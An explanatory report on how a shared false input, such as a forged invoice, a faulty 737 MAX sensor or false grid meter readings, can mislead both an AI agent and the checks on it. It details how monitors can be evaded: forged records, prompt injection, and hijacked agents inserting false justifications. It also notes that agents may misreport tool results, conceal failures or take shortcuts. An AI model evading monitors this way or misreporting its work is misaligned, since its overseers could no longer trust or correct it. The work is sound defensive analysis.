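# Shared inputs that mislead both an AI agent and the checks on it

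## What a shared input is, and why a second check may not help

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill, deleting a database or browsing the web, by calling software tools. Agents make mistakes, so designers often add a check, which is a person, model or program that judges an action before or after it takes effect. Even a good check can fail if it and the agent rely on the same document, sensor reading or tool output (whatever a tool returns to the agent, such as a file or a metric). One error in that item can lead the agent to take a wrong action and the check to approve it.

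*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes an agent that pays a company's suppliers. A thief forges an invoice e-mail from a real supplier, replacing the supplier's bank account number with the thief's own. The agent reads the e-mail and proposes the payment. A second model compares the proposal with the invoice, finds that the payee, amount and account all agree, and approves. The comparison was correct, but the model had only the forged invoice to check the payment against. In Zanolini's version, three strong models act as judges, but they amount to "one monitor counted three times" because they all read the same e-mail and the thief fools them all at once.

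Here, a monitor is an automated check that approves or rejects a proposed action. A source is a single record or reading that a check can test an action against, such as an invoice, a sensor reading or a database entry. A shared input is either a source that both the agent and its check depend on, or something further upstream that feeds several sources. Upstream inputs are easy to overlook. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two reviewers whose evidence seems separate because they query different software interfaces, although both interfaces read the same database.

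Sources are independent when no single fault or attacker's foothold can corrupt them together. The company's own vendor record would be independent of the invoice, provided nobody updates that record from incoming e-mail. Zanolini argues that even cheap models catch the fraud if one judge reads the invoice, another the vendor record and another the supplier's portal, because the forged document fools only the judge that reads it. Sometimes only one source exists, and the designer has to assume that some record, called a trusted anchor, is out of the attacker's reach. Accountants have long matched invoices against the purchase order and the goods receipt, and verified changed bank details separately. Most AI designers have not adopted this practice. In the designs that Zanolini reviewed, each monitor sees the agent's actions, the tool outputs and often the agent's reasoning, and only one design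 gives different monitors different sources.

### Forgeries, planted instructions and honest faults

A forged record, such as the invoice with the wrong account number, states a false fact and gives no instruction. The invoice can mislead a language model, a bookkeeper and a ten-line program that compares account numbers alike, because the payment matches what the invoice says. Training a model to resist manipulation does little here, since the wrong number can be the only thing wrong with the invoice.

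A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in data a model reads, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from the user. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted e-mail could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A fixed program that compares two fields does not follow instructions in text, so an injection cannot affect its result unless a language model fills in those fields.

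People fall somewhere in between. A clerk will not mistake a line in an invoice for an order from the boss. But one of Zanolini's examples is a fake security notice saying that a vendor is under investigation and nobody should pay it, and a careful clerk might well stop the payment. The clerk would take the notice as a fact, while a model may take it as a fact or as an order, so the line between forging and injecting is not sharp. The forged invoice is meant to cause an unsafe approval, where a check lets a bad action through, while the notice is meant to cause a false rejection, where a check blocks a correct one.

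A shared input can be wrong by accident, as when a cache returns yesterday's figures, a sensor gets stuck on one reading, or a metric leaves out half the traffic. Such faults can mislead models, people and fixed programs, just as a forged record can. But because nobody chose when the fault would occur or tried to make the false value plausible, a crude test for outdated or impossible values is more likely to catch it than a forgery.

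### Accidents, outsiders and hijacked agents

How much a check can still do depends on what has gone wrong and on what remains sound. In an accident nobody is attacking, and a fault arises somewhere upstream. He and Yu start from this case: reviewers query one stale cache, retrieve one corrupted document, call one faulty tool, or inherit one false premise from the agent that drew up the plan. Using models from three different families gives no protection against such a fault, on their analysis, because the corrupted figure reaches every model whatever its make. (They go on to count how few upstream faults are enough to reach a deciding set of votes.)

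The thief with the forged invoice is an outsider who controls one source. They can put anything in it, including false facts and instructions, and can study the checks beforehand. Zanolini assumes an attacker who knows the monitors and the rule that combines their verdicts. The outsider cannot control the other sources, and any defence that uses independent sources depends entirely on this limit. Whether the limit holds has more to do with mailboxes, passwords and who can edit which records than with AI.

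The outsider's text does more harm if it takes over the agent instead of only misleading it, because the agent then passes the attacker's claims on to the check. In Zanolini's setting, the agent attaches a free-text justification to each payment, and a hijacked agent could write there that the supplier had confirmed the new account by telephone. Every monitor reads the justification, including monitors whose own documents are clean, so it becomes another shared input. A hijacked agent might also show different versions of the payment to different monitors. Zanolini prevents this with a gateway that receives a single copy of the proposed action and forwards it to all the monitors.

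An agent that deceives on purpose is a separate problem. It belongs to AI control, the study of how to oversee a model that may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue hidden goals of its own. Such an agent can produce falsehoods even if every document in the company is accurate, whereas an agent misled by a forged invoice or a stale cache faithfully reports what it has read. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might catch the deceptive agent, but it will find nothing wrong with one that reasons soundly from a false invoice. A hijacked agent looks much like a deceptive one to a check, but its bad goal came from a piece of text, and a designer can try to keep that text away from the agent or limit what the agent may do after reading it.

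Checks against evidence can also miss an illegitimate request, however many sources they use, because they test only whether an action fits the request and the records. If someone has hacked the requester's account, or talked an employee into ordering a payment that should not be made, the action may still fit both. Zanolini excludes such cases by assuming that the request is legitimate.

### The arithmetic of a shared source

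Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action 1 time in 100, and its check misses 1 wrong action in 20. If the two fail independently, the chances multiply, and 1 action in 2,000 is wrong and goes unnoticed. Even a mediocre check therefore seems worthwhile, because it cuts the number of errors that get through by a factor of 20.

Now let both of them rely on a source that is wrong 1 time in 500, and assume that a wrong source always misleads both. Write *q* for the chance that the source is wrong, *a* for the agent's error rate when the source is sound, and *b* for the share of those errors that the check misses. An action goes wrong unnoticed if the source is wrong, or if the source is sound and the agent errs and the check misses the error:

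P = q + (1 − q)ab

With these numbers, P is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0005, or about 0.0025. That is 1 action in 400, five times the earlier rate, and four in five of the unnoticed errors now come through the source. The table compares the obvious responses, improving the check or adding a second one, with two changes to the evidence.

| Arrangement | Actions that go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Agent and check fail independently | 1 in 2,000 |
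| Both rely on one source, wrong 1 time in 500 | about 1 in 400 |
| The same source, and a check ten times better | about 1 in 490 |
| The same source, and a second check as good as the first | about 1 in 490 |
| The same source, and a check that never misjudges its evidence | 1 in 500 |
| The original check, and a shared source ten times more reliable | about 1 in 1,430 |
| The original check, reading an independent source that is also wrong 1 time in 500 | about 1 in 1,600 |

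A tenfold better check would have cut the rate to 1 in 20,000 if there were no shared source. But P can never fall below *q*, so no improvement to the check can bring the rate below 1 in 500. The shared source becomes the larger problem when it is wrong more often than *ab*, which here is only once in 2,000 actions.

The last row is a pessimistic estimate because it assumes that every fault in the check's own source leads the check to approve a wrong action. More often, the two sources would disagree. If the check's source is stale and the agent's is right, the check blocks a correct payment and somebody has to sort it out.

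The formula treats *q* as a frequency, which suits accidents. A thief who forges an invoice has chosen the payment, and for that payment *q* is 1 whatever the values of *a* and *b*, so a low average rate does not protect against an attack. *q* is also hard to measure from ordinary operation. When a shared source is wrong, the agent and the check agree, so a company that estimates its error rate from a log of their disagreements will miss these cases.

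### Common-cause failure, from reactors to software

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem more than half a century ago. Reactors carry duplicate safety equipment, which is useful only if the duplicates do not all fail at once. In early 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to search their designs for failures that could disable all the duplicates together, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors. A large government study of reactor accidents in 1975 used the term common-mode failure for multiple failures that "result from a single initiating cause", as the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) recounts. Engineers now mostly speak of common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail because of one event that affects them all.

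The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) gives two mundane examples: a wrong setting in the calibration procedure for several relief valves, and contaminated fuel that disables every emergency diesel generator at a plant. The fuel is literally a shared input. For those generators, the NRC collected 131 common-cause events between 1980 and 1995, partial failures included, and 1,346 independent failures. That is roughly one common-cause event in every eleven events, and common causes matter more with each duplicate that a designer adds. The engineering course notes *Common Cause Failure* give an example with ten components that each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If 1% of each component's failures come from a common cause, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

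An American rule for nuclear reactors covers a situation similar to that of an agent and its check. A reactor has a control system, which runs it, and a protection system, which shuts it down when something goes wrong. Criterion 24 of the federal design criteria for reactors allows the two to share a component or measuring channel only if the remaining system still meets every requirement for protection when that part fails. By that standard, a monitor may read the same invoice as the agent only if it could still do its job when the invoice is wrong, which the monitor in Zanolini's example could not.

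Software made the worry more pressing. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains that engineers could usually assume any common-mode failure in older analog equipment would come from something slow, like corrosion, whereas identical programs can all fail at the same instant. One proposed solution was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority decides. The reliability calculation multiplies the versions' failure rates together, as in the 1-in-2,000 figure, so it is valid only if the versions fail independently.

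John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on a million more, and a version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

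Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 126, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that failures would coincide, because people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Having been taught in the same classroom can't explain the shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

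Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Their own claims were fairly modest. They had tested one smallish problem and did not know whether the finding would carry over to others. They did not think it made N-version programming useless, only less reliable than one would expect from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

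The same finding carried over to AI programmers forty years later. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million tests, but there were 429. Majority voting among three programs still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, compared with 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests and the worst trio on 419. The failures that remained after voting are about what one would expect when two members of a trio share a mistake, and many of the programs did share one, in the geometry of the smallest circle around three points.

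The parallel with an agent and its check is close but not exact. The programs shared a specification, but Knight and Leveson did not blame it for the faults they found. Every test used sound data, and the programs failed because their programmers had misunderstood the task. A better programmer could have avoided such a mistake, or programs written by people who thought differently could have outvoted it. When an agent and its check share a forged invoice, the evidence itself is false, and both may reason from it without error. The experiment was not designed to detect that kind of problem. If the requirements themselves had been wrong, the reference program would presumably have been wrong in the same way, and the test would have recorded all 28 programs as agreeing.

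## False data in front of the human operator: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Minab strike

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. On each flight, a single faulty sensor set off an automatic system that pushed the nose down. Boeing counted on the pilots to notice and stop the system, but the same sensor also fed their stall warning and the captain's airspeed and altitude displays.

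The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The automatic system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a fixed control rule with no AI. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to raise the nose when the angle of attack is already high. During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

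### One vane and everything that depended on it

A 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, with a vane outside that turns with the airflow. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes two devices inside each sensor that separately measure the vane's angle. One sends its measurement to the computer that controls the stall warning. The other sends its measurement to the computer that works out airspeed and altitude, which passes the angle to the flight control computer that runs MCAS. The second device helps if the first one breaks, but a bent vane gives both the wrong angle.

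The aircraft has two flight control computers, which alternated running MCAS from one flight to the next. Each used only the sensor on its own side. On both accident flights, the left sensor was faulty and read far too high. The table combines KNKT's account with the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| What used the left sensor | Effect of the false reading |
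|---|---|
| MCAS | Brought the nose down repeatedly |
| Stall warning | Shook the captain's control column for most of the flight |
| Captain's airspeed and altitude | Both read lower than on the first officer's side |
| Captain's minimum-speed marking | Rose above the displayed speed, as if the aircraft were dangerously slow |
| Captain's flight director, which shows what pitch to fly | Pointed down when the first officer's pointed up (Lion Air) |
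| Autopilot | Lowered the nose to reach a false minimum speed (Ethiopian) |

A shaking column and a speed reading below the minimum both suggest an approaching stall, and the right response to a stall is to lower the nose, as MCAS was doing. A captain who checked these false indications against one another would have found that they agreed, much as a monitor would find that a payment matches the forged invoice behind it.

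The pilots still had some reliable evidence. The first officer's display used the right-hand sensor, and the standby instruments had their own pressure probe. The two trim wheels between the pilots turn whenever the stabilizer moves, regardless of the sensor readings.

### Lion Air 610

Engineers in Denpasar had installed the Lion Air sensor on 28 October 2018, two days after warning flags appeared in place of the captain's speed and altitude readings. It replaced a left sensor that had an intermittent break in its wiring. The replacement came from a repair shop in Florida and read 21° too high.

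The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, explains in its later review (FAA, 2020) that the aircraft's computers detect a failure in the sensor's circuit but label a wrong angle as valid if the circuit is working. The engineers had therefore made the problem worse by replacing a fault that the computers could detect with one that they could not. An installation test, done properly, would have exposed the wrong calibration, but the investigators could not establish that the engineers had done it properly.

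The first crew to fly with the new sensor saved the aircraft. On the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column shook throughout and the nose kept dropping. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says the crew noticed that the stabilizer was trimming by itself. The captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

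After landing, he reported that the instruments on the two sides had shown different speeds and altitudes and that a warning light had come on, but he left out the shaking column and the cutout switches. The engineers in Jakarta therefore addressed only the problems he had reported. They flushed the pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, got good test results and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning.

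The next crew took off at about 6:20. The captain's control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway. His display showed an airspeed of 164 knots while the first officer's showed 173. Soon afterwards, the captain's display showed an altitude of 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed, and the controller answered 900 feet.

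That sounds like an outside opinion, but it was not one. As KNKT explains, the aircraft's own transponder sends the altitude to the radar, and it takes the figure from one of the two air data computers on board. The first officer was trying to settle a disagreement between the two sides by asking one of them again, through the control tower. Less than a minute later the controller's screen showed 1,600 feet. So did the captain's display, while the first officer's showed 1,950. When the first officer later asked about speed, the answer was more useful, because the radar calculates speed over the ground from the aircraft's movement. (Ground speed still differs from airspeed, depending on the wind.)

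About two minutes after take-off, once the flaps were up, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew trimmed the nose back up almost every time but did not use the cutout switches. The first officer spent over a minute looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which addressed a different effect of the bad sensor, and then several minutes reading it out. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS.

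The captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's instruments were working correctly, but he trimmed for only one to four seconds at a time, which was too little to cancel MCAS's trim inputs. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force when the aircraft went into its last dive. The recording ended 66 seconds after the captain's request.

This differs from the forged invoice because the pilots never approved of the nose going down and fought it almost from the first activation. The false data kept them from seeing the cause and created several other problems they had to solve at the same time.

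### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that told MAX crews to use the cutout switches if a bad sensor reading caused repeated nose-down trim, and to leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Denpasar crew's example had encouraged the FAA, which concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what was happening and deal with it. The pilots remained the safeguard while Boeing worked on a change to the software.

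On 10 March 2019, seconds after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right sensor read about 15°. A simple test for impossible values could have rejected the left reading. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau describes how the computers kept using it and at one point calculated a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, without raising an alert.

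The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds and, using data from the same sensor, lowered the nose to gain speed that the aircraft did not need. After the autopilot disconnected and the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected the trim, but MCAS activated again. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, which was the right remedy, and the captain agreed 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

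The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The stabilizer was still set well towards nose-down, so both men had to pull to hold the nose up. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was also accelerating, and its speed limit was 340 knots. The right-hand display showed 360 to 375 knots, while the captain's showed 335 to 350.

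Less than a minute before the crash, the crew called up the list of faults, and the captain read out "Left Alpha Vane", the name of the sensor that had failed. By then they were close to losing the aircraft. They seem to have switched the electric trim back on, since the recorder shows two short trim inputs. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS acted for the last time, and the recording stopped 23 seconds later.

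American and Ethiopian investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. In comments on the Ethiopian report, the NTSB proposed a probable cause that included both MCAS and the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. It also suggested that a foreign object had damaged the sensor. The Ethiopian bureau lists electrical and flight-control faults from the preceding months and says that a bird strike cannot explain them. The NTSB (2023) also complained that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The dispute matters for judging how well a trained crew could have coped with the false reading, but it doesn't change how that reading passed through the aircraft.

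### Why Boeing relied on the pilots

Before an aircraft can be certified, its maker has to classify how serious each possible failure would be. The classification determines how strict the equipment's safety requirements are. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In making this rating, Boeing assumed that the pilots would respond in time.

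According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and, if the trim kept running, follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

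Boeing also tested the pilots' response in a simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this in flight. So the control column did not shake, the two airspeed readings agreed, and no speed or altitude alerts appeared. Boeing told the NTSB that the test concerned the response to unwanted MCAS activation, whatever the cause.

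Boeing's test estimated *b* in the earlier formula, the share of errors that the check misses when its evidence is sound. Boeing then relied on that figure where the cause of the error would also spoil the evidence. A developer can easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. If the developer inserts wrong payments into a set of accurate records and the monitor catches nearly all of them, the test still shows nothing about payments that go wrong because a record is false.

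The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of several alerts at once. On all three flights with a bad sensor, including the one that landed safely, the pilots responded differently than Boeing had assumed. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might set off, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit systems that direct the crew to the most urgent action. A similar problem arose before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, when blocked speed probes produced a series of messages that did not lead the crew to the underlying fault.

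### The alert that most airlines did not have

The MAX was supposed to warn of this kind of fault by displaying the message AOA DISAGREE to both pilots when the two sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. The difference was far larger on both accident flights.

Boeing had put the alert on every new 737 of the previous generation since 2006, and intended it to be standard on the MAX too. But its supplier's display software made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional dial that shows the angle of attack. Only about 20% of airlines had bought the dial, and Lion Air was not one of them. According to KNKT, Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board again concluded that safety was not affected, but the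 company then brought the correction forward.

Boeing had a case for regarding the alert as supplementary. Pilots fly by speed, attitude and altitude, and the checklist for the alert told them only that their speed and altitude readings might be wrong, without giving them any action to take. During a flight, the alert might therefore have been one more among many.

The AOA DISAGREE alert would probably have mattered more to the engineers on the ground in Jakarta. The Denpasar crew could not report the alert because it never appeared, and KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for it would have fixed the problem the crew described. If the alert had been in the log, the engineers would have had reason to examine the sensors instead of flushing pressure lines.

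### The redesign, and whether two sensors are enough

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and described the approved changes in November 2020. The flight control computers now compare both sensors, and MCAS does not activate if the readings differ by more than 5.5°. A light comes on to alert the crew that the function has failed, but they do not have to do anything.

Boeing chose a limit of 5.5° because two healthy sensors can differ somewhat, due to part tolerances and brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the fuselage. A tighter limit would let fewer false readings through but would disable MCAS too often. The errors on the accident flights, about 21° on one and initially 59° on the other, would both have exceeded the limit.

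Other changes reduce the harm if a false reading still gets past the comparison. The old MCAS reset itself whenever a pilot used the electric trim, and could push the nose down again five seconds later. The new version acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column. The FAA also required a monitor that compares the two computers' trim commands, and a working AOA DISAGREE alert on every aircraft.

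With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is right. That is acceptable for MCAS because switching it off is fairly safe. It normally acts only at high angles of attack, such as in a tight turn or close to a stall, so most flights never need it. A payment system that stopped whenever two records disagreed would cause more disruption, because it would block many correct payments.

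The sensor comparison also protects only MCAS. A bad left sensor can still shake the captain's control column and distort his airspeed reading, and the crew still has to deal with both. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA approved new training.

Those who consider two sensors sufficient can point to two safeguards that work together. Boeing stresses that MCAS will now operate only if both sensors agree, and that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. But a third sensor would let the computers outvote a faulty one and keep MCAS running. It could also help identify which pilot's display to trust.

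But adding a sensor of the same make would help less against a common-cause failure. Collins Aerospace makes the sensors on both sides, and if a repair shop miscalibrated them all in the same way, two or three sensors would give the same wrong angle. An error below 5.5° in a single sensor would also pass the comparison. The FAA addressed this risk at its source. Collins added an independent final check to its repair manual, and operators had to test both sensors on every MAX before it flew again. The European regulator, EASA, thought the problem went beyond MCAS and widened its own review to the entire flight control system and human factors.

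### The strike on a school in Minab

In the Minab strike, outdated intelligence may have played a role similar to that of the faulty sensor, but there is far less public evidence. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

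Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek* in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to *The Next Web*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Nobody has shown publicly whether a model selected the school, summarized a file about it or had nothing to do with it.

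Public evidence does not establish that Maven and the people who approved the strike relied on the same outdated record of the site. Other explanations also fit what officials have told the press. The approvers might have had newer images and not looked at them, or someone might have chosen the target without Maven. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, somebody did receive correct information, and the failure lay partly in what people did with it. An independent source of imagery would help against a shared outdated record, but it would do little good in an organization that ignores warnings.

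A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of about one every minute and a half, but that is weak evidence that nobody had time to check the school. Many people may have worked in parallel, and they may have reviewed some targets long before the war.

### What a person approving an agent's action sees

The MAX pilots had a second set of instruments fed by a different sensor, but a person who approves an AI agent's actions often has only what the agent provides. Typically, the agent pauses and the user sees a prompt describing the proposed action, then allows or refuses it. The user may also be able to open the agent's plan, its reasoning and a record of its tool calls.

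The agent writes the plan and the reasoning, and chooses which tools to call and what queries to send them. The tools' replies come from outside the agent, but a user who reads only the agent's summary sees only what the agent chose to pass on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes current agents as built to present their own processing "on their own terms", and argues that human oversight is meaningful only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

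An agent may misreport what a tool returned, conceal a failure, or give reasons that did not drive its action. A complete log can expose some of these errors, but it won't reveal that a source is false. An agent that proposes to pay the forged invoice can describe it accurately and even attach it, and the log will match its description. Nothing in the prompt suggests looking up the supplier's account number elsewhere.

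Users also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts rely on material that the agent may have produced or selected. Users who receive many prompts also tend to stop reading them closely, but even a careful reader cannot find an error that isn't visible in the displayed material.

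For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a flawed reference. The scientists found such problems by examining the outputs, logs and traces after the run, using their expert knowledge of how the work should be done. Someone who saw only a finished plot and a request for approval would have had much less information to judge by.

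Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. An approval button provides only part of this. Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork, and Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on other people's research, so both are more useful for understanding how errors get past an approver than for estimating how often they do.

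Both also recommend deliberate friction, meaning points where the agent stops and the user has to think. This takes time, and as Passi and Singh acknowledge, an agent is much less useful if every action needs review. Friction can help a user notice that an action does not fit the request, or that a log contradicts the agent's summary. It helps against a forged invoice only if the user checks another source during the pause. A payment prompt could make this easier by showing the account number from the company's supplier record beside the one on the invoice, provided that ordinary software retrieves the record and the agent cannot choose or edit it.

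## False meter readings that pass the error test: power grids

The redesigned 737 MAX compares two sensors before MCAS acts, while a power grid's control centre compares hundreds or thousands of meters, using a statistical test to find readings that do not fit the rest. The test works well for detecting a broken meter, but an attacker who changes the right group of readings together can mislead operators about the state of the grid without triggering it.

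### Estimating the state of a grid

Meters at substations and on lines measure quantities such as voltages and power flows. No meter is perfectly accurate, so software combines the readings with a model of the network to estimate the network's state. In the simplest model, the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus, which is a junction where lines meet. The voltage at each bus oscillates, and the angle is how far that oscillation is ahead of or behind the one at a reference bus. The power flowing along a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends, so software can calculate all the flows from the angles.

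Engineers write the relation between the state and the readings as

z = Hx + e

where *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles, *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, and *e* is the list of the meters' random errors. The matrix *H* depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying a state by *H* gives the readings that perfect meters would show. Engineers call this linear version the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current. The AC model is more accurate but nonlinear.

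Grids have more meters than unknowns, and because of the random errors, usually no state fits every reading exactly. The software chooses the state with the smallest total squared mismatch, giving more weight to accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here *W* holds the weights, which are the reciprocals of the meters' error variances. The residual is the remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂. The software raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that healthy meters seldom trigger the alarm. A common next step is to discard the reading whose residual is largest relative to its normal variation, and to estimate again.

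Operators use the estimate to work out whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line or a generator, and to decide how much each generator should produce. These decisions therefore depend on the same meter readings as the test that is supposed to protect them.

### A false change that leaves the residual alone

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker picks an error *c* to insert into the estimate, calculates a = Hc, and adds *a* to the genuine readings. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, because *Hc* is exactly how the readings would change if the state really changed by *c*. The new residual is

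(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the genuine readings pass the test, the false ones pass too, wherever engineers have set the threshold.

A small example is a grid with one unknown, *x*, whose true value is 10. Two meters measure *x* and a third measures 2*x*. All three are equally accurate, so the estimate is one-sixth of the sum of the first reading, the second reading and twice the third.

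| Situation | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meters are right | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attacker changes the first meter | 15, 10, 20 | 10.8 | 4.2, −0.8, −1.7 |
| Attacker changes all three | 15, 15, 30 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attacker cannot reach the second meter | 15, 10, 30 | 14.2 | 0.8, −4.2, 1.7 |

If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of about 2.45 gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The overall size of the residual is 4.6 in the second and fourth rows, so both would set off the alarm, but changing all three readings consistently would not.

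The alarm in the fourth row may not help much, because the correct reading has the largest residual. Software that discards this reading and estimates again will get 15, with no residual left. Engineers already knew that several bad readings could make a good one look wrong, and they had developed better ways to identify the bad ones. But Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that all these methods rely on the same residual to detect a problem.

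A consistency test detects disagreement among sources, not falsehood. If a thief forged an invoice, a purchase order and a delivery note to match, a monitor that compared the three would find nothing wrong. If the thief forged only two of them, a majority vote would reject the genuine one.

### Which meters to secure

To stay hidden, an attacker has to alter every meter whose reading would differ if the state really changed by *c*, so securing any one of those meters exposes that change. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba and colleagues, 2010) shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to expose all such changes. A basic set has as many meters as there are unknowns, and their readings alone determine the whole state.

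The attacker cannot alter the secured readings, so *c* must be a change of state that leaves them all unchanged. If those readings determine the state, the only such change is zero. The small example has one unknown, so securing any one of the three meters is enough. Securing a meter also helps with the fourth row of the table, provided the operators know which meter is secure and keep its reading when the others disagree with it. The secured meter then serves the same purpose as a trusted anchor in a payment check.

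Protecting every state variable in a large grid can be expensive, because there may be several hundred of them and securing a meter can mean guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communications. For operators with a smaller budget, Bi and Zhang (2013) proved in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that a chosen group of state variables is safe from hidden changes if and only if the secured meters alone determine those variables.

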